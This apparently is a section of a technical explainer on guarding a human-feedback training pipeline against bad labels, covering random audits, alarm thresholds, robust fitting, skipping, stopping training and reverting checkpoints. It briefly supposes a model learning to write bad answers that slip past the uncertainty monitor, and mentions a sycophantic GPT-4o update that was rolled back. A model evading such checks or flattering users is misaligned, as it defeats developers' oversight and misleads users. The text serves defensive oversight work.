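The 100 audits are the developer's only check on the 8,000 comparisons that the uncertainty measure did not flag. If the error rate among those rose from 2% to 10%, training would take in another 640 bad labels a day, and without the audits nobody would notice. Moving the audits to the 1,600 comparisons that are waiting would correct about 40 bad labels a day but remove this check.

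Of the 100 random audits, about 80 fall on unflagged comparisons. Suppose the developer raises an alarm when at least five of these 80 labels are clearly wrong. At the normal error rate of 2%, a false alarm occurs on about 2% of days, or once every six weeks. If the rate jumps to 10%, the chance of an alarm on the first day is 91%.

About 16 more audits fall on flagged comparisons that nobody has reviewed. Over a week, these estimate the 40% error rate to within about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that skipping is right at λ = 3. Ordinary reviews could not provide this estimate if reviewers took the most doubtful items first, because those items contain more errors than the rest. The remaining four audits fall on items that someone has already reviewed, so a second reviewer can check the first one's work.

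A drop in flags is no reason to stop auditing. The feedback may have improved, or the model may have learned to write bad answers that the uncertainty measure does not flag.

### The order of responses

A developer can rank the responses by how much useful feedback or training each one sacrifices, and reserve those that sacrifice the most for cases with the clearest evidence of damage.

| Response | When to use it |
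|---|---|
| Robust fitting | Always |
| Trusted review | An item is flagged and reviewers still have time that day |
| Skipping | Reviewers have no time left, and audits show that the remaining labels are too unreliable to use |
| Stopping | Audits raise an alarm, reviewers miss too many planted errors, or trusted scores of the model's current answers fall |
| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | Further checks confirm that the model has learned from bad feedback |

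**Robust fitting** comes first because it needs no reviewers, but it must leave reviewed labels at full weight. If every rater has favoured long answers, the model will too, and a doctor's vote for a short, correct answer will look like a mistake. A robust method that could reduce that vote's weight would discard the doctor's correction.

As the number of flagged items rises, reviewers take the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. The pipeline skips any remaining items whose chance of being labeled correctly is below the skipping threshold, and the robust method can handle the others.

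**Stopping** means that the model takes no further training steps, although the pipeline can still collect feedback. It is easy to reverse, so a single alarm justifies it, even though the alarm may be false. At the normal error rate, false alarms would interrupt training only about once every six weeks. Stopping also frees the reviewers to spend a full day's 500 reviews on random unflagged comparisons. They would expect to find about 10 wrong labels at an error rate of 2% and about 50 at 10%, a difference large enough to show whether the alarm was real. The developer should stop training as soon as there is an alarm, even if they have not yet tried skipping.

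**Returning to an earlier checkpoint** discards training, so it needs stronger evidence. A developer might do this instead of continuing with better feedback because a bad habit can take much longer to remove than to learn, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on honesty. The developer should choose the latest checkpoint from before the errors rose and confirm with trusted reviewers that its answers are sound. The developer must also keep feedback collected since that checkpoint out of training until someone has checked it, or the model will learn the same mistakes again.

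The developer also has to keep checkpoints long enough for the alarm to detect a change. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% triggers the alarm on only about 22% of days, so detection takes about five days on average. Keeping two weeks of checkpoints gives the developer a 97% chance of still having one from before the change when the alarm goes off. Keeping checkpoints does not help against a bias that was present from the start, because every checkpoint has it.

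### Which combinations have been tested

Researchers have tested parts of this sequence. The router described earlier combined review by a stronger judge with smaller estimates for unfamiliar comparisons, and Ye and Benton combined expert grading with a rule for stopping when the expert's scores fell. The judge and the expert were both language models, so reviewer fatigue was not a factor. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, but only after it had released the faulty sycophantic update.

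Studies of limited reviewer time have mostly concerned other tasks. Saketos and colleagues combined review with a queue for a question-answering system, and Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues combined review with simulated fatigue for image classification. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues used real people, but measured the accuracy of the verdicts and did not train a model on those verdicts.

None of these experiments combined all five responses, so the full sequence is a proposal. The rule that protects reviewed labels and the alarm at five errors are also proposals. To test the sequence, researchers could train several models with the same number of reviews but increasingly bad feedback, using reviewers who can tire. They could then check whether model quality falls gradually or suddenly after the reviewers run out of time.
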